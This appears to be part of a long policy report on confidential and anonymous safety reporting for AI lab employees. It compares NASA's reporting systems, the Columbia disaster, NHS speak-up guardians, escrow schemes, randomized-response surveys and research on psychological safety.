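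Boeing's experience is a reason not to open another channel after every failure. An Anthropic employee with an urgent doubt about a test, for example, might reasonably hesitate over which of the company's three channels to use. A lab with several channels could send all reports to the same intake team, so that choosing the wrong channel does no harm.

### NASA's system for its own staff

NASA also has a reporting system for its own hazards. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA give staff a way to report safety concerns anonymously to its top safety officials. The NASA Safety Reporting System (NSRS) opened in 1987, at first only for the shuttle program and later for all of NASA's activities.

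Employees and contractors can mail a paper form or, from inside NASA's network, report online. An independent contractor receives the report, removes the strip that identifies the author, and sends a transcript without the name to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*.

NASA calls this system anonymous, but in a 2006 procedure it defined "anonymous" as a promise not to disclose reporters' identities or use the information they submit to identify them. The contractor can see any name on the form, so a report with a name on it is confidential with the contractor and anonymous only to NASA. NASA's inspector general called the system "confidential" in an audit announcement republished by SpaceNews. NASA also warned in an older version of its instructions that it could not guarantee anonymity to anyone who reported a crime. Before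 using any channel labeled anonymous, an employee should find out whether the first recipient can see who wrote the report, and what might force that recipient to reveal the writer's identity.

NASA intends the NSRS as a backup. On the reporting form, it tells staff to report locally first, and to use the NSRS if nobody acts, if the response is unsatisfactory, or if they fear reprisal. This keeps routine hazards with the people who can correct them fastest, but a report may reach the NSRS late, after someone has spent days pursuing it locally.

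NSRS reporters get very little feedback. Under a NASA safety handbook (2023), staff who take a hazard to the center director's hotline or the ombuds office learn within 30 days what will happen, or when they will get an answer. NSRS reporters receive only a confirmation, because the system is "completely anonymous", and have to look for the outcome in a newsletter. But the contractor could in principle pass messages both ways without revealing a name, so the lack of feedback is partly a choice.

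The NSRS is also small. In 2022, NASA's *Notice of Information Collection* estimated 75 reports a year, and a January 2026 notice gave about the same figure, according to PolicyRisk's *NASA Streamlines Secret Safety Tips from Space Contractors* (2026). NASA makes these forecasts to comply with paperwork rules, and they may cover only contractors. We also can't conclude from the gap between these 75 reports and ASRS's 120,000 that confidential reporting works better than anonymous reporting, because ASRS serves a whole national industry, offers immunity and invites reports of minor incidents, while the NSRS serves one agency and asks people to try other channels first.

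### How the warnings about Columbia failed

The NSRS had existed for about sixteen years when the shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. Eighty-two seconds after liftoff, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. On February 1 Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

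The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three separate requests:

- On January 17 the head of the group that reviewed launch film asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale.
- On January 21 a manager at a NASA contractor, prompted by worried employees, asked another NASA manager, Lambert Austin.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

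Hale and Austin both contacted the military, and on January 22 it began preparing to take the photographs. NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several managers, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether anyone had a "requirement" for the photographs. None of the managers knew of one.

Those engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was. Rocha wrote another email, calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and recalling NASA's own safety posters about speaking up if something was unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other members of the team told investigators that pressing the point would have risked ridicule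 from peers and managers.

The warning also became weaker as it passed up to management. On January 24 the team presented its analysis to a crowd that spilled into the hallway. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that their computer model had been tested only on far smaller debris. An hour later a manager summarized the presentation orally for Ham's team. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said there was no safety problem. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

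The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account of the flight follows the engineers' concerns through emails, phone calls and meetings. It doesn't describe anyone using the NSRS, though someone may have. The Board observed that dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through NASA's hierarchy despite the anonymous system, which "supposedly encourages the airing of opinions". A task force had warned in 2002 that some of NASA's mechanisms might make it harder for workers to report anonymously.

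An anonymous report could have carried the message that Rocha wrote but did not send. It would have bypassed his managers, and nobody could have ridiculed him for it. But there are three reasons to doubt that it would have saved the crew.

In 2008 NASA accepted NSRS reports only by mail, not by telephone or email. If the same rule applied in 2003, an engineer who turned to the NSRS after the cancellation would have had only ten days for the form to reach the contractor, the contractor to process it, and headquarters to act.

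The NSRS report would also have gone to an office that already knew about the request. On January 22 a headquarters safety manager had called Bryan O'Connor, the head of the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, about possibly obtaining military images, and O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle managers. A blunt written warning might have influenced him more than that call did.

The third problem is that managers wanted someone to take responsibility for the request. The investigators found that managers asked who wanted the photographs instead of whether taking them was a good idea. An anonymous report would have had no author to defend it, and Ham might have dismissed it as one more request without a "requirement". In a better organization a request would not need a sponsor, but many AI labs probably also give more weight to a concern when a respected engineer argues for it in person.

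Managers also believed that nothing could be done if the wing was damaged, although they had not studied the question. The investigators recommended a technical authority rather than a better hotline. It would have funding independent of the shuttle program, control safety requirements and independently verify that each launch was ready. In a similar arrangement at an AI lab, a group whose budget and bonuses do not depend on the release date would decide whether testing is complete.

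### England's hospital guardians

Hospitals in England offer a more personal form of confidential reporting. In 2015 a review by the lawyer Robert Francis found that many National Health Service (NHS) staff who raised concerns suffered for it. Hospital trusts, which run NHS hospitals, then appointed Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. Guardians are usually employees of the trust, and colleagues can approach them in confidence. They normally take a concern to someone else to investigate, press for an answer and report back. They usually know who raised the concern, although staff can also report anonymously.

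The National Guardian's Office, which has supported the guardians, counted about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and about 32,000 in 2023–24. Over the same period, the anonymous share fell from around 18% to just under 10%, which may mean that staff came to trust the guardians. But the number of anonymous cases more than doubled, from roughly 1,250 to 3,000. Some staff still wanted anonymity even when they could talk to a trained colleague.

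In about 4% of the 2023–24 cases, or roughly 1,300, the person said they had suffered some detriment for speaking up. This figure doesn't measure the risk of retaliation very well, because it leaves out people who suffered later without telling the guardian and people who stayed silent because they expected to suffer. Only around a fifth of all cases involved patient safety or quality of care, and many of the others were about how colleagues behaved.

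The guardians' main weakness is that the trust employs them. A guardian can take a doctor's warning to the chief executive but can't make the chief executive act on it, and may worry about their own job if they press too hard. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended closing the National Guardian's Office, which supports the scheme nationally, and moving its functions elsewhere, but did not recommend abolishing the guardians in hospitals. The government accepted the recommendation to close the office and move its functions.

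### What each choice gains and costs

The table compares the three systems that place someone between the reporter and the people in charge.

| | ASRS | NSRS | Hospital guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | NASA, for the FAA | Independent contractor | Usually a colleague employed by the trust |
| Who knows the name | NASA's analyst, until the name is removed | The contractor, if the form gives one | The guardian, in about nine cases out of ten |
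| Protection | Waived penalties for many honest mistakes | Identity withheld from NASA | Promise of confidence |
| Volume | Over 120,000 reports a year | About 75 expected a year | About 32,000 cases in 2023–24 |
| Feedback | Possible call-back, proof of receipt | Confirmation and a newsletter | Personal |
| Main weakness | Can't order a correction | Slow, with little feedback | Depends on the employer |

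Confidential reporting is better for resolving technical concerns because the recipient can ask follow-up questions. Suppose an engineer reports, "The bioweapons testing on the new model was not finished." The recipient can ask which tests the team dropped, where the logs are, who approved the change and who else knows. The recipient can also judge whether the engineer was in a position to know, ask permission before sharing a revealing detail, and notice signs of retaliation, such as a suspiciously bad performance review.

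Most people who report anonymously through company hotlines never return to answer questions, so the recipient of an anonymous report often has only what the engineer wrote. This matters most for technical judgments, such as the colleague's worry that even ten days of testing was too short, because the recipient would need to understand the colleague's reasoning and perhaps challenge it.

The drawback of confidentiality is that the reporter has to trust the recipient completely. A compliance officer might carelessly reveal the reporter's name or mention it to a superior, or a court might order its disclosure. The recipient of a truly anonymous report can't disclose the name because they don't know it.

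Whether anonymous or confidential reporting surfaces more concerns depends on how many people trust the recipient. Suppose ten employees each know of a different hazard. With a trusted confidential recipient, eight report and the lab resolves six of the hazards, because it can ask questions. With an anonymous form, eight also report, but the lab resolves only four because the other reports are too vague. Now suppose that staff distrust the recipient and only three are willing to give their names. Even if the lab resolves all three hazards, it would resolve more with the anonymous form. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lab can't choose by comparing the quality of the reports it receives, since the confidential reports would look better in both cases.

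A lab can offer both by making confidential reporting the usual route and letting people withhold their names if they prefer, as the hospital guardians do. The share of reports that are anonymous then gives the lab some information about trust. If that share rises sharply after a reorganization, the lab should find out why, since trust may have fallen or people may be reporting different kinds of problems.

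### What AI labs lack

The ASRS model combines the advantages of anonymous and confidential reporting. NASA notes that railroads, health care, firefighting and cybersecurity have developed their own reporting systems. AI labs would find the ASRS model harder to copy because they lack several of the conditions that make it work.

The most important requirement for confidential reporting is a neutral recipient. NASA understands aviation, does not employ the airline pilots who send it reports, and can't punish them. No comparable body receives confidential reports from employees of every frontier AI lab. The outside evaluators who now work inside some labs have the technical knowledge, but they depend on the labs for access. A law firm or hotline vendor can keep an employee's name secret, but may not understand why a missing test matters.

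ASRS can also send its alerts to organizations with clear authority to act on them. When it warns of a confusing runway sign, an airport or the FAA can change the sign. If a neutral body learned that a lab had skipped a test, it might have nobody to tell except the lab, since a regulator may have no power to order a test that no law requires.

Aviation reports are also easier to make anonymous. Thousands of crews use the same airports and aircraft, so a report without its date and flight number could have come from any of them. Only six people could have written the engineer's report, even with the name removed, and removing enough detail to protect the engineer might also remove what the investigator needs.

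Airlines can learn from each other's near misses without revealing much commercially valuable information. A report about an AI lab's unreleased model could contain trade secrets or instructions for getting around a safeguard. A system shared by labs would need legal permission to receive such material, secure storage, and rules on what to pass to other labs. It would probably publish far less than ASRS does.

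The last difference is speed. ASRS is good at finding patterns across thousands of small incidents, while a lab may need to act on one report before a release two days away. The closest aviation equivalent for that is the urgent alert, rather than the monthly newsletter.

A single lab can still copy the practice of keeping reporters' names from the people who make decisions. It could pay an outside organization with technical staff to receive reports, question the people who file them and pass the reports on without names. The contract should bar the lab from asking for names and bar managers from ending the arrangement because they dislike a report. The outside organization should also be able to reach the board the same day, without going through the executives responsible for the release. Otherwise the lab would repeat the weakness of the NSRS, whose contractor could hide an engineer's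 name but could forward the warning only to an office that had already deferred to the shuttle managers.

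## Keeping the reporter unidentified when few people know the facts

An outside organization can keep an engineer's name from the lab, but if only six people knew that tests had been shortened, a manager who reads an accurate report may still be able to work out who wrote it. Some of the concerns a lab most needs to hear are therefore the hardest to raise anonymously, because often only a few specialists are close enough to the work to notice the problem.

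Labs and reporters can make identification harder, but they usually have to give up speed or detail. Surveys that deliberately record some answers wrongly can protect people well, but they give investigators very little information.

### How six possible authors become two

Only someone who knew the facts in an anonymous report could have written it. At a large company, thousands of employees could have written a complaint about parking. For most problems on a research team, far fewer people could have written the report, because each person works on a narrow task and everyone knows who was in which meeting.

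Suppose the engineer's report arrives on a Tuesday evening and uses the team's nickname for the missing tests. A manager who wants to find out who wrote it starts with six people and suspects each with probability one sixth. Two of them learned only on Wednesday that the tests had stopped, and two others never use the nickname. The manager now suspects each of the remaining two with probability one half.

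A manager who has narrowed the possible reporters to two people is far from proving which one filed the report, but can leave both out of a planning meeting anyway. Weak anonymity can therefore also hurt a colleague who reported nothing.

The probability is one half only if the manager has no other reason to suspect either person. If one of them had objected to the shorter tests in a meeting, the manager might think that person three times as likely as the other to have written the report, and would then be 75% sure. The manager could easily be wrong, since someone who objects openly has less need of an anonymous form. People who speak up in meetings may be blamed for reports that others wrote.

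### What gives authors away

| Clue | How it points to the author | What the reporter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Few people knew a fact in the report | Leave out facts that an investigator can find in records |
| Timing | The report arrives just after a meeting, or before some colleagues had heard | Wait, if the danger allows it |
| Earlier objections | Someone has already made the same argument | Avoid repeating its wording |
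| Work devices | Logs show who opened the form or copied a file | Use a personal device outside the company network |
| Writing style | Favorite words, spelling and punctuation | Rewrite the text in plain language |

Reporters have the most control over what they write. The engineer could write only, "Bioweapons testing on the new model lasted three days instead of ten. Compare the plan with the logs." That is enough for an investigator to start. If 60 employees can open the logs, any of them could have noticed the gap, so the manager can't be sure that the author is one of the six.

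This works because many people can read the record the missing tests left. The engineer's colleague thinks even ten days would have been too few and has to explain why, and teammates may recognize whose argument it is.

Work devices are risky for reporters because employers can monitor email, phone calls, system logs and even personal devices connected to company systems (*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, 2026). A frontier lab has good reason to keep such records, since it has to stop people from stealing its models. But a manager could also use them to see who downloaded test logs an hour before a report arrived.

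Writing style used to be a minor worry because few managers could identify an author from a page of text, but language models have changed that. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a machine learning conference. On a sample of these reviews, it identified the reviewer 76% of the time when given a list of 3,672 possible reviewers.

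The risk depends heavily on how much a person has published. The model identified none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but 76% of those it rated as very familiar. A well-known safety researcher is therefore at greater risk from this technique than a junior engineer. Short texts were also harder to attribute, which is another reason to keep a report brief.

Unlike the model in this study, a lab would have years of messages from each employee and might need to choose among only six people. Those conditions would probably make junior staff easier to identify, though Desai and colleagues did not test this.

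Even a text with little personal style can help narrow down who wrote it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) found that a language model could pick a paper's author from five experts in the same field 42% of the time, using only the title and abstract. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and human researchers were right 11% of the time. The models did better when the candidates worked on unrelated topics, so they might be worse at telling apart six people who worked on the same test.

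Rewriting the text with AI makes the reporter harder to identify but doesn't remove the risk. In one set of private peer reviews, Desai and colleagues found that rewriting cut the share of authors that two models could name from about 41% to about 15%. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also reports that guided rewriting makes news writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning. An employee of an AI lab should not use the employer's own chatbot for this, because the company may keep a copy of the original. The reporter also needs to check that the rewrite keeps the technical facts right.

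A lab should forbid anyone from using such a model to identify who wrote a report. Employees can't easily check whether managers obey the rule, and OpenAI's reported use of ChatGPT to trace leaks gives them a reason to wonder whether managers will.

### Outside mailboxes

Many companies pay an outside vendor to receive anonymous reports. The vendor hosts the form and passes on the text without the sender's network address. It also gives the reporter a case number and a password for a mailbox, where investigators can leave questions and the reporter can answer without giving an email address.

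When an outside vendor runs the reporting channel, the lab never handles the technical data that could identify the reporter. But employees have to trust the vendor to discard or protect that data, and most anonymous reporters never return to read follow-up questions.

The reporter's answers in the mailbox can also help identify them, because each one may rule out more people. If an investigator asks, "Were you at Monday's meeting?" and three of the six people who know the facts were there, a truthful answer leaves only three possible reporters. "How do you know?" is even riskier. "Which record would confirm this?" is a better question because the answer is about the evidence.

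An outside recipient with technical knowledge could also rewrite the report before passing it on, replacing the team's nickname for the tests with a neutral description. In the example, the manager could not then have ruled out two people based on the report's wording. The reporter should approve the new version, since an editor who doesn't know the project could remove an important detail.

### Delaying and pooling reports

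The outside recipient can also hide when a report arrived. If it forwards reports only on the first of each month, the manager can't tell that the reporter already knew about the tests on Tuesday. The two colleagues who heard on Wednesday could then also have written the report, so the manager has four suspects instead of two, each with probability one quarter.

But a report that arrives on a random day would wait about two weeks on average, and the engineer's report might arrive two days before the model's release. Delay is better suited to lasting problems, such as a monitoring team that is always short of staff. For urgent reports, the recipient could immediately alert someone who can stop the release, and tell the team's managers later.

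Pooling means combining several reports into one summary, such as "four reports this quarter concerned shortened tests". If the reports come from different teams, many people could have been the source. But an investigator can't do much with a summary that doesn't identify a test. A small lab may also receive only one or two safety reports a year, too few to combine.

### Escrow

Some employees would report a problem if they knew someone else was reporting it too. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose in *Information Escrows* that a trusted intermediary keep a report sealed until a second person names the same problem, then forward both. They designed the idea mainly for sexual harassment, where the first accuser is often alone in facing attacks on their credibility. Callisto, a nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault, uses the same principle to match people who name the same perpetrator.

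People who report through an escrow know that nobody will forward their report alone, though they don't know whether they are the first or second to file. Investigators also receive two accounts from people who hadn't seen each other's, so one is less likely to have copied the other.

The main drawback is that many reports are never matched. In a simulation of harassment by university professors, Ayres and Unkovic found that nearly 75% of reports in escrow stayed sealed when the intermediary required two matching reports, and 97% when it required three. They call their model crude, and the percentages depend on assumptions about how many people each professor harasses.

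Escrow can also reduce the number of problems that get investigated, because some people who would have complained directly use the escrow instead. The chance that a harasser faced an investigation rose by as much as 37% or fell by as much as 18%, depending on how many victims would have complained directly and how many of those switched to escrow. Escrow helped most when very few people would otherwise have complained.

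Escrow could reveal the shortened test less often than an ordinary anonymous form would, even though six people know about the test. Suppose each of them independently has a 20% chance of filing an ordinary anonymous report. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If the lab offers only escrow and each person is still 20% likely to use it, the chance that at least two do, as escrow requires, is about 34%. To reveal the test as often as the ordinary form, escrow would need each person to be about 38% likely to use it, nearly twice the original 20%.

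Escrow also hides reporters less well than it may seem. If the manager knows that two of the six have reported, each of the six has a one in three chance of being a reporter, compared with one in six for a single report. The two reporters benefit because neither has to report alone.

Matching reports is harder when they describe a technical problem than when they name a harasser. One engineer may write "biology tests incomplete", while another describes the same problem as "release checklist false". The form could ask each person to choose a model and a test from a list, but the system might never match a concern that doesn't fit the list.

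A manager could also file a false report to find out whether a real one is waiting. Ayres and Unkovic say escrow systems should include protections against this. They also want people to remain free to send a sealed report on their own. A lab could build on that by letting the reporter set a deadline. For example, if no match has arrived two days before the release, the intermediary would ask them whether to send the report anyway.

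A lab should be careful about treating the number of reports as proof of guilt. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that combining accusations about different offenses can make each witness's report nearly worthless as evidence when the punishment is severe. This result applies less when two engineers report the same missing test, because an investigator can check the logs.

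### Why random errors can protect reporters

Investigating a problem can reveal that someone reported it. If a lab compares test plans with logs only when it receives a report, the team's manager will know that someone has reported something as soon as an investigator asks for the logs.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyze this as a game between someone in charge, a person who may be misbehaving, and a witness. The person misbehaving threatens to punish the witness if an investigation follows. The threat is effective when the person in charge investigates only when the witness reports, because an investigation then reveals that the witness spoke. If investigations sometimes happen without a report, they are weaker evidence against the witness, and it is harder to direct the punishment at witnesses who reported.

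A lab could hide which checks follow a report by also checking some tests at random. Suppose it runs 20 large sets of tests a year and receives reports about two of them. If it investigates those two and checks four others at random, a manager whose tests are checked can infer only a one-in-three chance that someone reported them. The random checks take up investigators' time, but they may also uncover problems that nobody reported.

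Surveys can use the same idea by adding random errors to the answers. The economist Stanley Warner proposed an early version, called randomized response, in 1965. For example, each respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is yes.

However, frightened people can ignore the die and say "no". If everyone does that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. To prevent this, the survey software can itself change some "no" answers to "yes" while recording every "yes" correctly. Economists call this method hard garbling.

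Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, set out when a worker who has a problem to report will answer "yes" in such a survey:

B + (1 − π)(S − pK) ≥ 0

Here B is the worker's own satisfaction from speaking up, and S is the good that the recorded answer does. The worker thinks the answer will leak with probability p, and K is the harm they would suffer from retaliation if it does. The software changes a "no" to "yes" with probability π.

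The errors encourage honesty in two ways. They reduce K, because someone who sees a leaked "yes" is less sure that the worker said it. They also make silence less safe, since the software may record a "yes" anyway, which is why (1 − π) appears in the formula.

For example, suppose B is 1, S is 2, p is 0.5, and K is 10 if everyone believes a leaked "yes". If the software changes no answers, the total is 1 + (2 − 5) = −2, so the worker says "no". If the software changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes", and a reader of the leaked file would believe a "yes" with probability 0.42, K falls to about 4.2. The total is then 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 2.1) = 0.92, so the worker says "yes".

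*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) confirmed in laboratory experiments that using software to add errors to people's answers produced better information than direct questions alone. Randomized response worked better than the paper's theory predicted, so people don't always take the safest option. False accusations slightly distorted the results.

### The test in Bangladeshi garment factories

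Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath tried the method at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The trial's registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, dates it to autumn 2021. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute surveyed 2,245 workers by phone outside working hours, asking whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

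The researchers randomly assigned workers either to be asked directly or to answer through software that recorded two out of every ten answers as "yes" whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained this beforehand and promised workers that if they answered "yes", "you won't be the only one". The table shows the share of workers who reported harassment when asked directly with no extra protection, and how much that share rose when the software altered answers, after correcting for the false "yes" answers.

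| Type of harassment | Direct question | Increase from adding errors | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

Workers seem to have been responding to the protection itself rather than being reassured by the longer explanation. After the protected questions, Boudreau and colleagues asked everyone directly about another sensitive topic, supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and the two groups gave similar answers. Confusion doesn't explain the result either. About 9% of workers in the protected group got at least one question about the method wrong, but the effect remained large when the researchers counted all of them as having said "no".

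The study also included two simpler measures. Friendly conversation before the sensitive questions had no clear effect, and neither did leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. The workers may have assumed that the company could identify them anyway.

The extra reports are probably mostly true, but the experiment can't prove it. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers who have not been harassed don't claim that they have, which is plausible where such claims carry a stigma. The assumption would be weaker at a lab where some employees want to stop a release for reasons other than safety.

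The results also show that an escrow rule requiring two reports would have missed most cases. In teams with at least one victim, the estimated chance of finding a second was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. These figures may overstate how isolated victims were, because they cover only about seven workers per team in teams of at least 15. A shortened test differs from harassment because several people usually see it happen.

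AI researchers will understand the method more easily than garment workers, who had less than seven years of schooling on average. But the researchers may be more suspicious of the software, because they know how easily it could store the original answers. The outside body that runs the survey should therefore let employees inspect the code. A larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), may show how many errors work best. It is designed to compare different error rates among about 5,400 workers, but the registration lists no results yet.

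### What twelve recorded "yes" answers mean

Suppose an outside survey team asks 40 employees whether they know of a safety test that someone cut short without telling senior management. The survey software changes each "no" to "yes" with probability 0.2. The final file contains 12 "yes" answers, or 30%.

If s is the share of employees who really said "yes", we would expect the file to show s + 0.2 × (1 − s), because the software also turns a fifth of the others into "yes". Setting this equal to 0.30 gives:

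s = (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.125

The best estimate is therefore 12.5%, or five people. If the file leaks, the probability that someone recorded as a "yes" really said "yes" is 5/12, or about 0.42. Without the errors, it would be 1. The software never changes a "yes" to "no", so a leak would clear the 28 people recorded as "no" and leave 12 possible authors.

Protection is also weaker for people a manager already suspects. If the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer said "yes", and then finds a "yes" next to the engineer's name, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 83%. The survey should therefore not store names or identify teams as small as six, even though leaving out team details did little to encourage the garment workers to report.

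The estimate of five people is very uncertain. If the 40 employees are a random sample from a larger staff, the standard error is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40) / 0.80 ≈ 0.09

The standard error is nine percentage points, so the usual 95% range runs from zero to about 30%, or 12 of the 40 respondents. Even if nobody had really said "yes", the software would produce 12 or more "yes" answers about 9% of the time. With 400 respondents and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to about three points.

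If the 40 employees are the whole group of interest, the only uncertainty comes from the software's errors, and the standard error is 7.4 points. The survey team can reduce it much further by setting the number of forced "yes" answers in advance. The team randomly picks eight of the 40 places in the survey, and the software records a "yes" for whoever fills them. Under independent switching, the software might force five "yes" answers or eleven, but now it always forces eight. The only remaining uncertainty is how many of those eight people would have said "yes" anyway. Boudreau and colleagues' formula then gives a standard error of 2.6 points.

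Forcing a fixed number of answers to "yes" protects reporters less than switching each answer independently at random. If the file contains 12 "yes" answers and the software forced only eight, at least four people must really have said "yes". With independent switching, the software could have produced all 12. The risk is greater in small groups. In a team of five with one forced answer, two recorded "yes" answers prove that someone complained. A lab that fears leaks should use independent switching, or fix the number across all staff instead of within each team. The survey tool safely-report supports both methods.

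### What the survey leaves out

The survey can suggest that five people know of a shortened test, but not which test, which model or whether all five mean the same one. Nobody knows who they are, so they can't be asked. Follow-up questions about each model would bring out more detail, but splitting five people among eight models would leave numbers too small to distinguish from the errors. A yearly survey would also probably miss a test cut short two days before a release.

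The result can still prompt the lab to compare all its recent test plans with the logs. That check would find the missing seven days, and the team's manager would have no single report to trace. The lab could also publish the estimate and invite detailed reports. An engineer who learns that about four other people gave the same answer may be more willing to explain what happened. If the logs don't show the problem, someone still has to describe it.

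## Making it safe and useful to speak openly

A lab will learn most quickly that a team cut its bioweapons tests short if the engineer says so in the release meeting, where the five colleagues who also know can confirm or correct the account. Open discussion also suits the engineer's colleague, who thinks even ten days would have been too few, because other specialists can challenge that reasoning on the spot.

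A lab should therefore rely on open speech first and keep an anonymous channel for people who are too frightened to speak openly. But telling staff to speak up is not enough. The US nuclear regulator has a detailed procedure for open dissent, and many who used it believed doing so had hurt their careers.

### What psychological safety is, and what goes with it

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the modern idea of psychological safety while studying medical teams in the 1990s. Businessballs' *Building Psychological Safety* recounts her finding that the best hospital units reported more errors than the others. A hospital that judged its units by reported errors would therefore have punished the best ones. In a 1996 paper, Edmondson suggested that staff in well-led units were more willing to admit mistakes, while staff elsewhere hid them.

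Edmondson then studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and reported in 1999 that members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help and discuss mistakes. These teams also tended to perform better. She treated psychological safety as a belief that a team shares, so it can differ between teams in the same company. A lab's average survey score could look healthy even if the team testing for bioweapons risks was afraid of its manager.

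Later research has found similar patterns in many workplaces. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) used data on more than 4,300 employees in over 500 teams at a global healthcare company. Teams whose members felt safe voicing ideas were more innovative and stable, and performed better. The meta-analysis by Sherf and colleagues found that people who felt safer held back less.

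These correlations don't show that making a team feel safer will improve it. Success may make people feel safe, since a manager whose project is going well has less reason to snap at bad news. A good manager may also separately reassure staff and run better tests. When one questionnaire asks about both safety and silence, a person in a good mood may give favorable answers to both.

### A trial with managers

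Castro and colleagues also ran a randomized trial at the healthcare company, which is better evidence of cause. They assigned managers to a control group or one of two treatment groups. Managers in the treatment groups received emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each team member, according to *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, an extract on bobmorris.biz from the researchers' article.

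In one treatment, managers used the meetings to ask employees what mattered to them and where they needed support. In the other, the meetings focused on getting tasks done. Meetings about employees' needs increased psychological safety, while meetings about tasks helped only in teams that already had a moderate level of it. The treatments also led employees to rate their teams as more innovative and their leaders more highly. The treatments worked especially well for junior leaders and in teams that were mostly men.

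A lab could easily copy this treatment, which took only an email and some of a manager's time. The results also suggest that a weekly check on whether the tests are on schedule may do little to help a frightened team. A manager could instead ask, "What about this release worries you, and what would you need to be comfortable with it?"

The trial does not yet show that such meetings would surface a skipped test. Most of the reported benefits are employees' own impressions of their teams, and the workers were not deciding whether to release a dangerous product. Castro and colleagues also described a much larger study in November 2022, with over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, than in the 2025 version of the paper. A better test for an AI lab would randomly assign the meetings to some teams and count how many previously unknown problems each group raised before a release.

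### The argument that anonymous channels make open speech harder

James Detert and Ethan Burris argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that anonymous channels undermine the openness that companies want. Detert had earlier studied employees' untested beliefs about speaking up. Ombuds Blog's *HBR Article Poses Questions for Ombuds* (2016) quotes the pair's three objections at length.

Detert and Burris argue that offering anonymity confirms employees' fears, because the subtext is "It’s not safe to share your views openly in this organization." An engineer who had never thought it risky to speak up in a release meeting might wonder why the company had set up a secret way to complain.

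An anonymous channel could discourage people from speaking openly, but the evidence is thin. In the experiment with evening MBA students, those who had a hotline were less willing to tell management about a problem. They may have become more afraid or simply preferred the easier option. In English hospitals, where staff can report anonymously to Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, the anonymous share of cases fell as the total grew. More people evidently gave their names despite having an anonymous option, although nobody knows what would have happened without it.

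Many employees already think speaking openly is risky, whether or not their employer has an anonymous hotline. In 1994, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, described using its formal dissent process as "suicidal to your career". That process required a named dissenter or a go-between. If an anonymous channel does suggest that speaking openly is dangerous, a lab can reduce that effect by how it introduces the channel. For example, telling staff "Tell your team first, and use this form if you can't" is less alarming than putting up posters about retaliation throughout the office.

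Detert and Burris also object that anonymous criticism can start a hunt for its author. At one large company they studied, some bosses responded to anonymous complaints by demanding, "Who said this?!" Many employees there and elsewhere said they filled in online surveys at libraries and coffee shops because they feared their employer would trace their computers.

A boss may try to identify an anonymous critic, and this is a real danger, especially when only six people could have written the report. But the same boss would already know whom to punish if the critic spoke openly. Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) describes a study of 138 pairs of coworkers in Belgium. Employees whose coworkers saw them as offering more "constructive resistance" to a supervisor were more likely to describe that supervisor as abusive, for example through ridicule or the silent treatment. This suggests that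 open criticism and bad treatment often go together, but it doesn't prove that speaking up caused the abuse, since abusive supervisors may provoke resistance.

Their most convincing objection is that anonymity makes problems harder to fix. Someone investigating an abusive manager has to interview the accuser and check the story with others, and the manager can often tell who made a complaint about a specific incident. The objection applies strongly to technical judgments, such as the colleague's doubt about the ten-day plan, and much less to the missing tests, because the logs would show that they were missing.

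Despite these objections, labs where people are afraid to speak up still need an anonymous channel. Suppose two labs each have 20 hidden problems. At the first, people speak openly and raise 18 of them in meetings. An anonymous form brings in one more, but it also attracts three reports that people would otherwise have made in a meeting, and these take weeks longer to resolve. The form might do more harm than good there. At the second lab, people are afraid and raise only four problems openly. The form brings in six more, which more than doubles the number the lab hears about, even if some of the reports are vague.

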